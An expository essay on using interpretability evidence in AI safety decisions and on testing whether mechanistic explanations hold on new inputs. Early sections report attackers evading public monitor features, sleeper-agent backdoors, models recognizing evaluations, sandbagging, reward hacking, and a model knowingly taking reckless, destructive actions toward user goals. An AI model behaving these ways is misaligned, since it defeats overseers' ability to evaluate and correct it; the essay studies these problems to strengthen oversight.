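A team that tested the 20-feature probe only on familiar jailbreaks would have overestimated it. Its features have labels, so people might also have trusted it more than the ordinary probe, which works better but doesn't explain anything. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) tested probes on many other datasets and likewise found that adding sparse features to ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement.

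The ordinary probe's success is good news for monitoring, and Smith and colleagues expect such probes to be a useful, low-compute way to detect unsafe behavior in leading models. But two new jailbreaks can't represent everything an attacker might try. Barez and colleagues warn that once a monitor's features become public, attackers can design inputs that don't activate them.

Evidence on deception is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues discuss "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to hide a harmful behavior until a trigger appears. Standard behavioral tests missed the behavior, but a 2024 study detected it from the models' activations, which is a strong argument for looking inside models. Still, the researchers knew what they had planted, and a probe that detects planted deception may not detect deception that a model develops in another way.

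A search that finds no deception is weaker evidence when it covers only part of a model or a simplified proxy. In an example from Barez and colleagues, researchers analyze 30% of a model's computations and report finding no circuit for deception. The circuit could be in the other 70%. If they searched a proxy instead, it could lack a mechanism that the model has. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state how much they searched, for example that "no deception circuit was found" among the highest-scoring tenth of components, instead of claiming that no such circuit exists.

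### Internal evidence in release decisions

Anthropic's 2026 system cards show how one developer uses such evidence. They include "white-box" analyses, which examine a model's internals, alongside many behavioral tests.

One use of interpretability is to check whether behavioral tests are reliable. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, without saying that it noticed. In a February 2026 system card, Anthropic describes inhibiting a model's internal representations of being tested while running behavioral audits.

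Developers can also use interpretations to decide which transcripts people should read. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored internal activations on a large scale during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. According to *Section 4b*, a set of third-party notes on the model's system card, the company chose sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task). It flagged transcripts in which those features were unusually active, grouped them and filtered them for concerning behavior. A wrong label matters less here because people can check a flagged transcript directly. Missed transcripts are the greater problem, since nobody will look at them.

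Internal evidence can also make a model look worse than its behavior alone would. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Its behavior alone would not have shown whether it had misunderstood what it was allowed to do. Like an overly favorable explanation, this finding depends on researchers having labeled the model's internal states correctly.

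The September card for Mythos 5.1 puts its white-box analyses in a chapter on the reliability of the alignment assessment, next to a check for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests). In the same card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". The company attributes this change to uncertainty after incidents involving models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations, not to a new finding about their internals.

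Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) likewise combines many claims to argue that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely. It cites experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training of the models in question and the alignment assessment. The report also lists ways the argument could fail. For example, models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and some misalignment may appear only in certain contexts and be harder to find than expected.

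Critics think the cards are still too confident in places. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026) praises that card for being thorough and honest about its limits, but argues that Anthropic underestimates how often the model recognizes tests. It also argues that the AI evaluators come largely from the same model family, so they may agree because they share assumptions. It doesn't conclude that the model is unsafe.

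For Mythos 5.2, an AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or higher means that internal signs of treating the situation as a test were connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the card gives little or no indication of how the model's behavior changed in these cases, or by how much.

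An imperfect measure of test awareness can make the correction for it too small, so the model looks safer than it is. Suppose the model misbehaves in 1% of situations when it doesn't recognize a test and never when it does. If it recognizes 43% of the tests, the audit will find misbehavior in 0.57% of transcripts, and the true rate will be 1.75 times as high. But if the internal signs of awareness miss many cases and the model actually recognizes 95% of the tests, the audit will find misbehavior in 0.05% of transcripts, and the true rate will be 20 times as high.

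### The case for using imperfect evidence

Developers can still use evidence from a model's internals before they understand them completely. Barez and colleagues recommend "defence in depth", in which several different safeguards can catch one another's failures. Lee, Liu and colleagues argue that internal evidence can improve on behavioral tests by detecting faulty reasoning behind correct answers and by predicting failures. They add that this requires reproducible and falsifiable claims, and they think many current interpretations don't meet that standard.

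Olah's argument for interpretability starts from the limits of behavioral tests. If AI safety turns out to be very difficult, simple techniques may appear to work and then fail in subtle or abrupt ways. He sees interpretability as a risky bet that could provide convincing evidence that safety is this difficult.

Whether imperfect evidence is enough also depends on the conclusion someone draws from it. One suspicious mechanism can justify an investigation, even if the rest of the model is not understood. But declaring a model safe because its known mechanisms look harmless requires confidence that no other mechanism makes it unsafe.

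Suppose that 10 out of 100 models have a hidden fault. Behavioral tests find 6 of the faulty models and internal checks find 5. If the two methods fail independently, using both leaves about 2 faulty models undetected. If the internal checks find only models that the tests also find, 4 remain undetected, the same as with the tests alone. But a company that trusts the internal checks enough to drop the behavioral tests will miss 5.

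## Testing an explanation on inputs it was not built from

A developer can check whether an explanation is too favorable before relying on it. The check needs inputs that played no part in building the explanation, and predictions that someone wrote down before running the model on them. One way to do it is as follows:

1. State the explanation as a rule that gives an output for every input of some kind, and say which kinds of input it covers.
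2. State a cruder rule that also fits everything observed so far, and find inputs on which the two rules give different outputs.
3. Freeze the proxy. Its directions, cluster centers, masks and thresholds must all come from the original data.
4. Run the model and the proxy on the same new inputs. Measure agreement, the accuracy gap with its sign, and how many of the model's errors the proxy reproduces.
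5. Repeat the test with retrained models and other kinds of new input, and report each kind separately.

The second step keeps the test from being too easy. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) likewise recommends tests that can distinguish between competing accounts of what a component does. The third step matters because refitting the proxy to the new inputs produces a different proxy, whose success doesn't show that the old one would have worked.

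The sign in the fourth step is easy to neglect. *Certified Circuits* (2026) finds circuits on one set of images and tests them on shifted ones, but judges them by their accuracy. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, its circuits reached 95% accuracy, compared with 78% for the full model, so the two can have given the same answer on at most 83% of the photographs. Higher accuracy is good for a classifier, but as a description of the original model, the circuit overstates the model's accuracy by 17 points. The 95% is also the highest result among circuits of different sizes, and choosing the highest favors circuits that beat the model.

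Testing an explanation on one kind of new input isn't enough, since a circuit that transfers to one variant of a task can fail on another. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that even high-level findings can depend on the random seed used in training.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

Suppose a network closes round and square brackets, and researchers build a proxy from strings nested at most two deep. They conclude that the network finds the last unmatched bracket. A cruder rule also fits these strings. It chooses the most recent bracket that opened at an odd depth when the current depth is odd, and the most recent one that opened at an even depth when the current depth is even. The two rules always agree on strings with only two levels, but they disagree after `([[]]`. The current depth there is 1, so the first rule chooses the round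 bracket, while the cruder rule chooses the square bracket that opened at depth 3 and has already closed.

The researchers freeze the proxy and test it on 500 longer strings, still nested at most two levels deep, and 500 short strings nested more deeply. The numbers are invented.

| New strings | Both right | Only network right | Only proxy right | Both wrong | Network's accuracy | Proxy's accuracy | Accuracy gap |
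|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 340 | 10 | 135 | 15 | 70% | 95% | +25 points |
| Deeper | 315 | 135 | 10 | 40 | 90% | 65% | −25 points |
| All | 655 | 145 | 145 | 55 | 80% | 80% | 0 |

The network and the proxy are equally accurate overall, but they give the same answer on only 71% of the strings. The proxy is much more accurate than the network on longer strings and much less accurate on deeper ones. With 500 strings of each kind, chance could account for only about four points of the 25-point gap in accuracy.

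On deeper strings, the proxy also makes 40 of the network's 50 errors, compared with about 18 if their errors were unrelated. It seems to have captured a real weakness in the network, such as confusing depths that differ by two, and to exaggerate it. On longer strings, it makes only 15 of the network's 150 errors, so it mostly lacks whatever causes them. The written rule, "finds the last unmatched bracket", is right on every string, so it overstates the network's accuracy by 30 percentage points on longer strings and 10 on deeper ones.

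### Predicting which rule a network follows

Li and colleagues tried to predict how their 270 bracket classifiers would behave on new inputs. They trained the classifiers on strings for which counting brackets and checking their nesting give the same labels. They trained 15 networks for each combination of layers (one, two or three), attention heads per layer (two or four) and weight decay (three levels). All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings of the kind used in training.

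The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 strings with equal counts but incorrect nesting. Sixty-six accepted every string, as the counting rule requires. Only three rejected every string, as the nesting rule requires, although 28 rejected at least 90%.

They also studied 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. A model should turn "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" It can follow either of two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary to the front. All 79 models were perfect on sentences where the two rules agree. The models diverged on sentences such as "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the first rule produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

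Li and colleagues predicted the rule from attention on familiar inputs alone. They call a position in a bracket string a violation if more brackets have closed than opened by that point. In `()))`, the third and fourth positions are violations. A head tracks violations if its attention from the end of the string is above some threshold for every violation and below it for every other position, or the reverse. They counted the heads that did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings containing both violations and other positions.

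No one-layer network had such a head or learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the new strings. Of all the networks that did so, 68% had such a head. The others may check nesting without a visible pattern, since Wen and colleagues had shown that uniform attention is enough for matching brackets.

A stricter test applied the predictor to networks that were not used to fit it. The score is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen network that follows the nesting rule above a randomly chosen one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

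| Information used | Networks with settings seen before | Networks with new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a head tracks violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Only depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When similar networks were available for comparison, the training settings alone predicted the rule better than attention did. Attention became useful when the combination of depth and weight decay was new. Someone examining a new model is closer to this second case, but the predictions were also less accurate in it.

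Of the 79 question models, 59 have a head that attends to the main clause's auxiliary just before the question begins. The published figures imply that about 45 of those 59 favored the main-clause rule on new sentences, compared with about 8 of the 20 models without such a head.

### Heads that predict a rule and work against it

The heads that track violations come in two main types. A violation-detecting head always attends more to violations. A sign-matching head attends to violations if the string's last position is a violation, and to the other positions if it isn't. Among the networks with a head that tracks violations, 81% had only the sign-matching type.

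Li and colleagues then forced every head to attend equally to all earlier positions. Networks whose heads detected violations on the new strings became less accurate on them, so those heads probably help to apply the nesting rule. But networks whose heads matched signs on the new strings became more accurate. Sign-matching heads are therefore a good indication that a network follows the nesting rule, even though they make it follow the rule less well.

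The new strings have equal counts, so their last position is never a violation. A sign-matching head therefore attends to everything except the violations, which are the positions that show the string is wrong. Spreading attention equally gives the violations a larger share, which may be why accuracy rose. The researchers suggest that the heads are a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They doubt that the heads are left over from early training, because weight decay tends to remove unneeded parts but made these heads more common.

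About 25% of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings consistently favored violations on the new ones. This may come from how the researchers built the data. Every familiar string with a violation has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so its running count (opening minus closing) ends above or below zero, while the new strings end at exactly zero. The "sign-matching" label was therefore based on strings that gave no evidence of what a head does at zero.

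The results of ablation also changed with the data. Equal attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the new ones. Across networks, the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. Li and colleagues suspect that backup circuits compensate for the lost attention on familiar strings but become unreliable on other strings. Hu and colleagues found that later components can partly make up for ablated heads, by an amount that varies between inputs. Chance may also have weakened the correlation, because the average drop on familiar strings was only six out of 1,000. An ablation that does no harm on familiar inputs is therefore weak evidence that a component doesn't matter.

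This reversal did not occur in the question models. Ablating the heads that predicted the rule changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one point on average, and every model still got all the familiar ones right.

### A heuristic that appears only on unfamiliar strings

Eighteen of the bracket networks accepted a new string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise, a rule nobody had designed the data to test. They wrongly accepted `())(` and correctly rejected `))((`. About 55% of the new strings begin with a closing bracket, so these networks were right about 55% of the time.

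These networks can't have relied on this heuristic for familiar strings, because it accepts half of the familiar strings it should reject and would score only 75%. Someone explaining the networks from familiar strings would therefore conclude that they count brackets or check nesting. On the new strings, counting would score 0% and checking nesting would score 100%. The networks score 55%, so the counting explanation understates their accuracy by 55 points and the nesting explanation overstates it by 45.

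All 18 were among the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay. Every one-layer network trained with weight decay learned to count. Many of the networks that ended up counting had also gone through a stage of about 55% accuracy on the new strings. Li and colleagues infer that the heuristic is left over from early training, and that the network learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on others. They didn't isolate the components responsible. Still, the case shows that a network can contain a rule that has no detectable effect on any familiar input but controls its answers on unfamiliar ones.

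### Predicting individual errors

Li and colleagues predicted which rule a whole network follows, while *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) predicts which individual answers will be wrong, mainly in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its best method, counterfactual simulation, starts from a known mechanism and checks whether the model still uses it.

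For example, in the task of identifying indirect objects, the researchers have already found a part of the activations that encodes whether the answer is the first or second name in the prompt. To test a new prompt whose answer is the first name, they copy this part of its activations into the model's activations for another prompt, such as "When Tom and Anna went to the park, Tom gave a ball to". The model normally answers "Anna", but if the copied part encodes the first position as expected, the answer changes to "Tom". The researchers repeat this with several other prompts. The more often the answer changes as expected, the more likely they consider the model's answer to the new prompt to be right.

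They compared this with the model's confidence in its answer and with a probe on the last token's activations. The table shows one prompt change for each of the five tasks and, for confidence, the best of four versions. The scores have the same meaning as before, but here they measure how well each method ranks right answers above wrong ones.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Last-token probe | Counterfactual simulation |
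|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? Different currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Indirect objects, different language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exam, added distraction | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, reworded prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

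Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of the 10 changes tested. Its advantage was large where researchers know the mechanism well and small on the exam, where they know only how the model handles the multiple-choice format. On familiar exam questions, confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation (0.81 compared with 0.79).

This is good evidence that a mechanism found on familiar inputs can help detect errors on unfamiliar ones. But the method needs the model's activations on each new prompt, so a developer can't use it to predict which kinds of prompt the model will fail on. It would be more useful for monitoring the model during use, though this would require running the model several extra times per prompt.

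Huang and colleagues found that the parts of the activations a model uses for its answer predict errors more reliably than other parts do. The result for sign-matching heads seems to contradict this because the two studies addressed different questions. Researchers can use a head to tell which kind of rule a network learned even if the network doesn't use that head to apply the rule. For judging a single answer, checking the steps that produced it is more helpful.

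### Building inputs that should cause failure

Knowing a mechanism can also lead researchers to inputs that nobody would otherwise have tried, like the stray brackets that caused errors in Gao and colleagues' sparse model. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) does this with Claude 3.5 Haiku. In text with a fixed line width, Claude has to predict when a line ends from tokens alone, without seeing the layout. One prompt has lines of at most 50 characters. Its last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42 characters. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so Claude should start a new line.

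The researchers found that Claude adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break, compares the total with the width of earlier lines and checks whether the next word fits. Some of the attention heads involved attend from one line break to the previous one. When the researchers looked at a wider range of text, they found that in records of changes to computer code, these heads sometimes attend instead to the characters `@@`, which mark the start of a section.

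They inserted `@@` into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length. The heads now attended partly to `@@`, and Claude no longer predicted the line break. As a control, they inserted 180 different pairs of characters in the same positions. Most pairs had only a moderate effect, and the line break usually remained the top prediction. The few that strongly disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols, and pairs that drew more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt it more.

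The control makes it unlikely that any odd insertion would have had the same effect. However, the account of how Claude counts characters in ordinary text implied, if anything, that Claude would keep counting correctly. The researchers found the weakness because they examined the same heads on other kinds of text, as Olah recommends.

In small models, the explanation itself can predict the failure. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers. It writes the answer from left to right, so it has to know about carries before it reaches the columns that cause them. For a middle digit of the answer, they found that the model combines three facts:

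- the sum of the two digits in that column
- whether the next column to the right produces a carry by itself
- whether that column adds up to 9 and the one after it produces a carry

The model can therefore handle a carry that passes through one column of 9, as in 45 + 55, but not one that passes through two. In 445 + 555, the units produce a carry, and the tens and hundreds each add up to 9. The written rule uses only the hundreds and tens to work out the thousands digit. Neither column produces a carry on its own, so the rule gives 000 instead of 1,000. Quirke and Barez tested the model on such sums, and it did badly, as expected.

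In random five-digit sums, a carry passes through two or more columns of 9 about 1.4% of the time. An ordinary test would show accuracy near 99%, but the explanation that the model has learned addition would be wrong about almost all of these sums. The researchers had deliberately added more of them to the training data, so they aren't strictly out-of-distribution. The researchers' explanation predicted the failure, which persisted despite this extra training data.

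Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, then trained 46 models with more layers or more attention heads and added more long carries to their training data. Twenty-nine of them made fewer than 10 errors in a million questions. All the accurate models that can add contain the parts of one algorithm, which marks each column as definitely carrying, definitely not carrying or undecided, and then settles the undecided columns. The models differ in how they assign these steps to heads.

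A prediction is more convincing if a simpler explanation gets it wrong. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, studied how Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B add three-digit numbers. They propose that the models look one column ahead when writing a digit and have to guess if that column adds up to 9. A cruder explanation would be that the models find carries difficult. The two explanations disagree on these sums:

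| Sum | Is there a carry? | Tens column | Prediction if carries are difficult | Prediction from looking one column ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 252 + 163 | Yes | 11 | Errors | No errors |
| 256 + 142 | No | 9 | No errors | Errors |

On 100 sums of each kind, the models did well on the first and struggled with the second, as the lookahead rule predicts.

The researchers' overall accuracy figure is weaker evidence for the rule than the targeted sums. They calculate that the rule should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to Gemma's 97.1% and Mistral's 94.6% on prompts without an example. But this calculation treats all 19 possible totals of a column as equally likely. The most common total is 9, which 10 of the 100 pairs of digits produce. With random digits, the rule would be right 95% of the time, which fits Mistral well and understates Gemma's accuracy by about two points.

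### Prediction or mechanism

Li and colleagues argue that predicting what a model does is a worthwhile goal, even if the explanation doesn't match the model's mechanism. They point out that other sciences often rely on correlations. For example, geneticists have linked red hair with a different response to painkillers, and this link is useful even before anyone knows its cause. Someone deciding where to use a model may need only a reliable forecast of its errors.

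If all we have is a correlation, we don't know when it will stop holding. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports that a model's skill tends to carry over between two formats when both engage the same units. The paper acknowledges that it has no theory of why this happens or when it should fail, and that a guarantee would require knowing what the units compute. The drop from 0.85 to 0.73 on networks with new settings shows that such links can weaken even within a single study.

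Mechanisms matter most when a model behaves correctly for the wrong reason. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: Introducing a Symbolic-Mechanistic Approach to Interpretable Evaluation*, trained two small models to write database queries from requests that might use different words than the database does, such as "url" for a column called "website". Only one model saw the list of column names during training. The other presumably memorized which names go together. It still got 93.5% of table and column names right on test questions, compared with 99.1% for the first, but it would probably fail on a database with different names.

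To detect this, the researchers changed a name in the list and checked whether the model's preference shifted, whether restoring the activation at that name undid the shift, and whether this happened in the same layer as for other questions. The model trained with the list passed all three checks on 76% of questions. The other model had no training in using the list but still passed on 59%, so passing the checks is weak evidence of the right mechanism. The models differed far more in how many queries they got completely correct when given the list, with 94.0% for the first and 10.4% for the second.

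Tests of mechanism can also confirm one step of a computation without establishing that the later steps will succeed. Huang and colleagues found parts of early layers that did very well on intervention tests but predicted errors poorly. They think the model computes these parts correctly whether or not its final answer is right.

Biderman and colleagues treat successful prediction as necessary but not sufficient for understanding, which seems the better position. An explanation that fails on new inputs shouldn't be used to support a claim that a model is safe, however well it does in ablation tests. One that succeeds is useful for similar inputs, even if the mechanism it describes is wrong. Knowing the mechanism matters when someone wants to work out which untested inputs are dangerous. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, could not have found `@@` by correlating accuracy with general statistics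 of attention.

### Choosing new inputs when the training data are unknown

Li and colleagues knew exactly which strings were in their networks' training data. Developers of large language models rarely publish theirs, so an outside researcher often can't tell whether an input is new to the model. An explanation may pass a test on supposedly new inputs because the model was trained on many similar ones.

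Huang and colleagues worked around this by treating names, numbers and wordings that are common in pretraining text as familiar. They then changed details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the currency format, the language or the spelling, and kept the changes that clearly lowered the model's accuracy. A drop in accuracy is a practical sign that something has changed for the model, but it could also mean that the new prompts are harder. Keeping only these changes also excludes the ones the model handles well, so the results can't show whether an explanation would wrongly predict failure on them.

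Researchers know which inputs they used to build the explanation, so they can define "new" relative to those. For instance, the payment assistant's features came from conversations without forwarded emails, so forwarded emails are new to the explanation whether or not the model saw any in training. Testing on such inputs can show whether the explanation extends beyond the data used to build it, but not how the model handles something it has never seen.

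To test an explanation on new inputs, researchers can write inputs that are unlikely to exist anywhere, for example with invented names or random combinations of facts. They can also test whether answers stay the same when an input changes in ways that shouldn't matter, even if they don't know the right answer. Lee and colleagues consider such invariances a promising way to predict behavior on unfamiliar data, but they say that detecting failures to generalize is a significant challenge for current interpretability.

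It is also harder to know what to look for in a large model. In the bracket experiments, the researchers designed the data around two rules and could compare 270 networks, yet 18 of those networks followed a third rule on the new strings. With a single large model, researchers have no such set of networks to compare, random variation and individual heads matter less, and nobody has a list of the rules the model might have learned. Researchers can at least vary length, language, format and subject separately and publish every result, including those for changes that made no difference.

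## Searching for the worst case and proving bounds

Researchers who pick new inputs by hand may overlook the ones that matter most. Other methods depend less on the researchers' choices. Some search for the inputs or ablations that most undermine an explanation, and others use the model's weights to calculate a lower bound on its accuracy.

### Swapping activations that should be equivalent

Any explanation of a network implies that some changes to the network shouldn't matter. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) turns this into a test. Suppose one part of a network is explained as only checking whether the first number in the input is above 3. That part's activation on (5, 6, 7) should then be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4). If another part is unimportant according to the explanation, its activation should be replaceable with its activation on any other input.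 Causal scrubbing starts at the output and works backward through every step in the explanation, making random swaps of both kinds. It then measures how well the network still performs.

Redwood applied this to a small transformer that labels strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced with 99.99% accuracy. The explanation made three claims:

1. Two attention heads check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and starts with an opening one. A third head checks that the nesting depth never drops below zero. The answer depends on these three heads.
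2. The first two heads rely on the first symbol and on an earlier head, which computes the proportion of opening parentheses.
3. The third head relies on whether the depth is negative at each position.

For example, `())(` passes the first check and fails the second. To test the first claim on this string, we could replace the first two heads' outputs with their outputs on `(())`, which also passes the first check, and the third head's output with its output on `))((`, which also fails the second. We would take everything else from a random string. If the claim is right, the network should still answer "unbalanced".

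| Claims tested | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 84% |
| All three | 72% |

On this scale, 100% is the network's normal loss and 0% is its loss when the labels are shuffled. The score falls as the claims become more specific, because more specific claims allow more swaps. The last test combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run.

A score of 72% sounds better than it is, because it corresponds to a loss of 1.22. A program that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26%, the share of balanced strings in the data, would have a loss of only 0.57. The scrubbed network was right on 82% of strings, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced", but it was very confident when it was wrong. One of the method's developers later admitted to being confused about what such scores mean, and suggested judging explanations by whether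 they help with a practical goal, such as finding inputs that fool the model.

Causal scrubbing can also pass an explanation that is wrong. An early version of the first claim left out the check for an opening parenthesis at the start, and it still recovered 88%. Adding the check raised the score to 93%, but the first score gave no sign of the omission because the two versions agree on most strings. The method can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. For example, it could not have distinguished counting from nesting on strings where both rules give the same answer.

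Some of these errors make an explanation look better than it is. If an explanation omits parts of the model that work against the right answer, like GPT-2's negative name movers, the method scrambles those parts, and the parts the explanation does describe seem to account for more of the model's performance than they do.

Random swaps can also remove a signal that would have exposed a mistake. When the researchers swapped the third head's whole input at each position, the network recovered 77% of its performance. When they swapped parts of that input separately, it recovered 84%, even though this version made more detailed claims. They concluded that the improvement wasn't legitimate, because the more detailed explanation also permits the swaps that gave 77%. They proposed using an adversary to choose the most damaging test an explanation allows.

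Redwood also tested an account of induction heads in a two-layer language model without MLPs. A simple version recovered 35% of performance, and a version with additional pathways recovered 86%. In the worst case, the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the explanation.

### Inputs on which circuit and model differ most

A circuit can match a model well on average and still fail badly on some inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looks for such failures in three published circuits. Two are from GPT-2 small, one for identifying indirect objects and one for completing a range of years. The third is from a small attention-only model and predicts the name of the next parameter in a Python function's documentation.

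They paired each of 1,000 ordinary prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, which supplied the activations for everything outside the circuit. For each of the million pairs, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of predictions:

KL = Σ P(model) · log(P(model) / P(circuit)), summed over all tokens.

The KL divergence is zero if the model and the circuit make identical predictions. If the model were certain of one token, a KL divergence of 5 would mean that the circuit gave that token a probability of less than 1%.

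| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Years | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The circuit for indirect objects often did worst on prompts about a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that parts of GPT-2 outside the circuit become active when a prompt mentions something romantic. Seven of the ten worst cases for the Python circuit shared one corrupted prompt, which contained a parameter named `file`. The circuit tended to predict `file` even though the word didn't appear in the ordinary prompt. The circuit for predicting years did better, and its top prediction matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

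The averages are also high, probably because the test was harsh. In the original tests of the circuit for indirect objects, the two prompts differed only in their names, but here they could also mention different objects and places. A high KL divergence shows that the circuit's output differs from the model's, but not whether the circuit does better or worse.

This search relies on random sampling, so it can miss rare failures. The researchers calculated how many samples are needed to bound the KL divergence on a given share of inputs. With 1,049 independent samples, for example, one can be 95% confident that at least 99% of all inputs have a KL divergence no higher than the value that only about 0.5% of the sample exceeds. The worst 1% could still be far higher. The bound also applies only to prompts of the kind sampled, and the prompts about indirect objects mention only eight different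 objects.

The measurement itself can produce extreme results. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, use the measure

unfaithfulness = |1 − faithfulness|.

Like Miller and colleagues' percentages, these scores can become extreme on prompts where the model's own preference is weak. Wu, Tonin and Cevher argue that very poor scores often don't indicate a bad circuit. Their measure also doesn't show the direction of the error, since faithfulness scores of 0.5 and 1.5 both give an unfaithfulness of 0.5.

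Another finding, which is harder to dismiss, is that the models used different circuits for differently worded prompts on the same task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for matching verbs to subjects fell into two groups with almost no overlap. A search for the worst case within one set of wordings could therefore miss a mechanism that appears only with other wordings.

### Ablating every combination

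Researchers can also search for the most damaging ablation. The usual test deletes everything outside a circuit at once, which allows errors to cancel. Suppose a circuit gives the right answer a lead of 2, and two discarded parts add 3 and −3. Deleting both leaves the lead at 2, so the circuit passes. Deleting only the part that adds 3 changes the lead to −1, and the model gives the wrong answer. Both parts matter, but the usual test misses this. Pruning can exploit this cancellation, which may be how Drori obtained a circuit for a nonsense task.

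*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) therefore tests many combinations of deletions while it looks for the model's parts. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts that each read from one direction and write to another. A separate function estimates how important each part is for the current input, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method multiplies each part by a random number between its importance and 1, and trains the parts so that the output stays the same. A part with importance 1 always stays intact, while one with importance 0 may be partly or completely removed, and any combination of these removals can come up during training.

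With thousands of pieces, however, random deletions mostly average out and almost never produce the most damaging combination. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) added an adversary, an optimization procedure that adjusts the multipliers to change the output as much as possible. When applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the method produced about 10,000 pieces that the model used, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token.

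The model's loss on new text was 2.71. It rose to 2.84 with random deletions, a level the original model had reached after 27% of its training. With only the important pieces left, it was between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. These simplified versions therefore predict text worse than the model does, on average. The adversary did far more damage, depending on how many steps it had to search:

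| Steps | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the model | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.26 | 40.22 |

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition isn't at all robust to 160 steps or more, but don't consider complete robustness desirable. An unrestricted adversary can break even a correct circuit by exploiting noise. Suppose the circuit gives the right answer a lead of 4, and 1,000 irrelevant pieces each add or subtract 0.01 at random. Together, they typically change the lead by about 0.3. But if the adversary deletes the 500 or so pieces that happen to help, the remaining 500 lower the lead by 5, and the circuit gives the wrong answer.

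In this evaluation, the adversary must choose one setting per piece and use it for a whole batch of text. Noise that helps on one input may hurt on the next, so deleting it no longer does consistent damage. The adversary can still delete one of two pieces that cancel each other on every input. This restriction makes the test fairer, but someone still has to decide how many steps a faithful decomposition should withstand.

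### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Even a strong adversary may miss the worst case. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead use an explanation of a model to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. They write a program that calculates the bound from the model's weights and prove that the true accuracy can't be lower. The program uses the worst case for any part of the model's behavior that the explanation doesn't cover.

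Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 possible inputs. An explanation describes one part of a network, and that part favors the right answer on every input, with a lead of 8 on 600 inputs, 4 on 300 and 1 on 100. The explanation therefore implies perfect accuracy. But the rest of the network causes 70 errors, so the true accuracy is 93%. The accuracy we can guarantee depends on what we can prove about the rest:

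| What we can prove about the rest of the network | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| It changes the lead by less than 5 | 60% |
| It changes the lead by less than 3 | 90% |
| Its exact effect on every input | 93% |

No valid proof can guarantee more than 93%, however convincing the explanation sounds. If the explanation leaves out too much, the guarantee is weak but still true.

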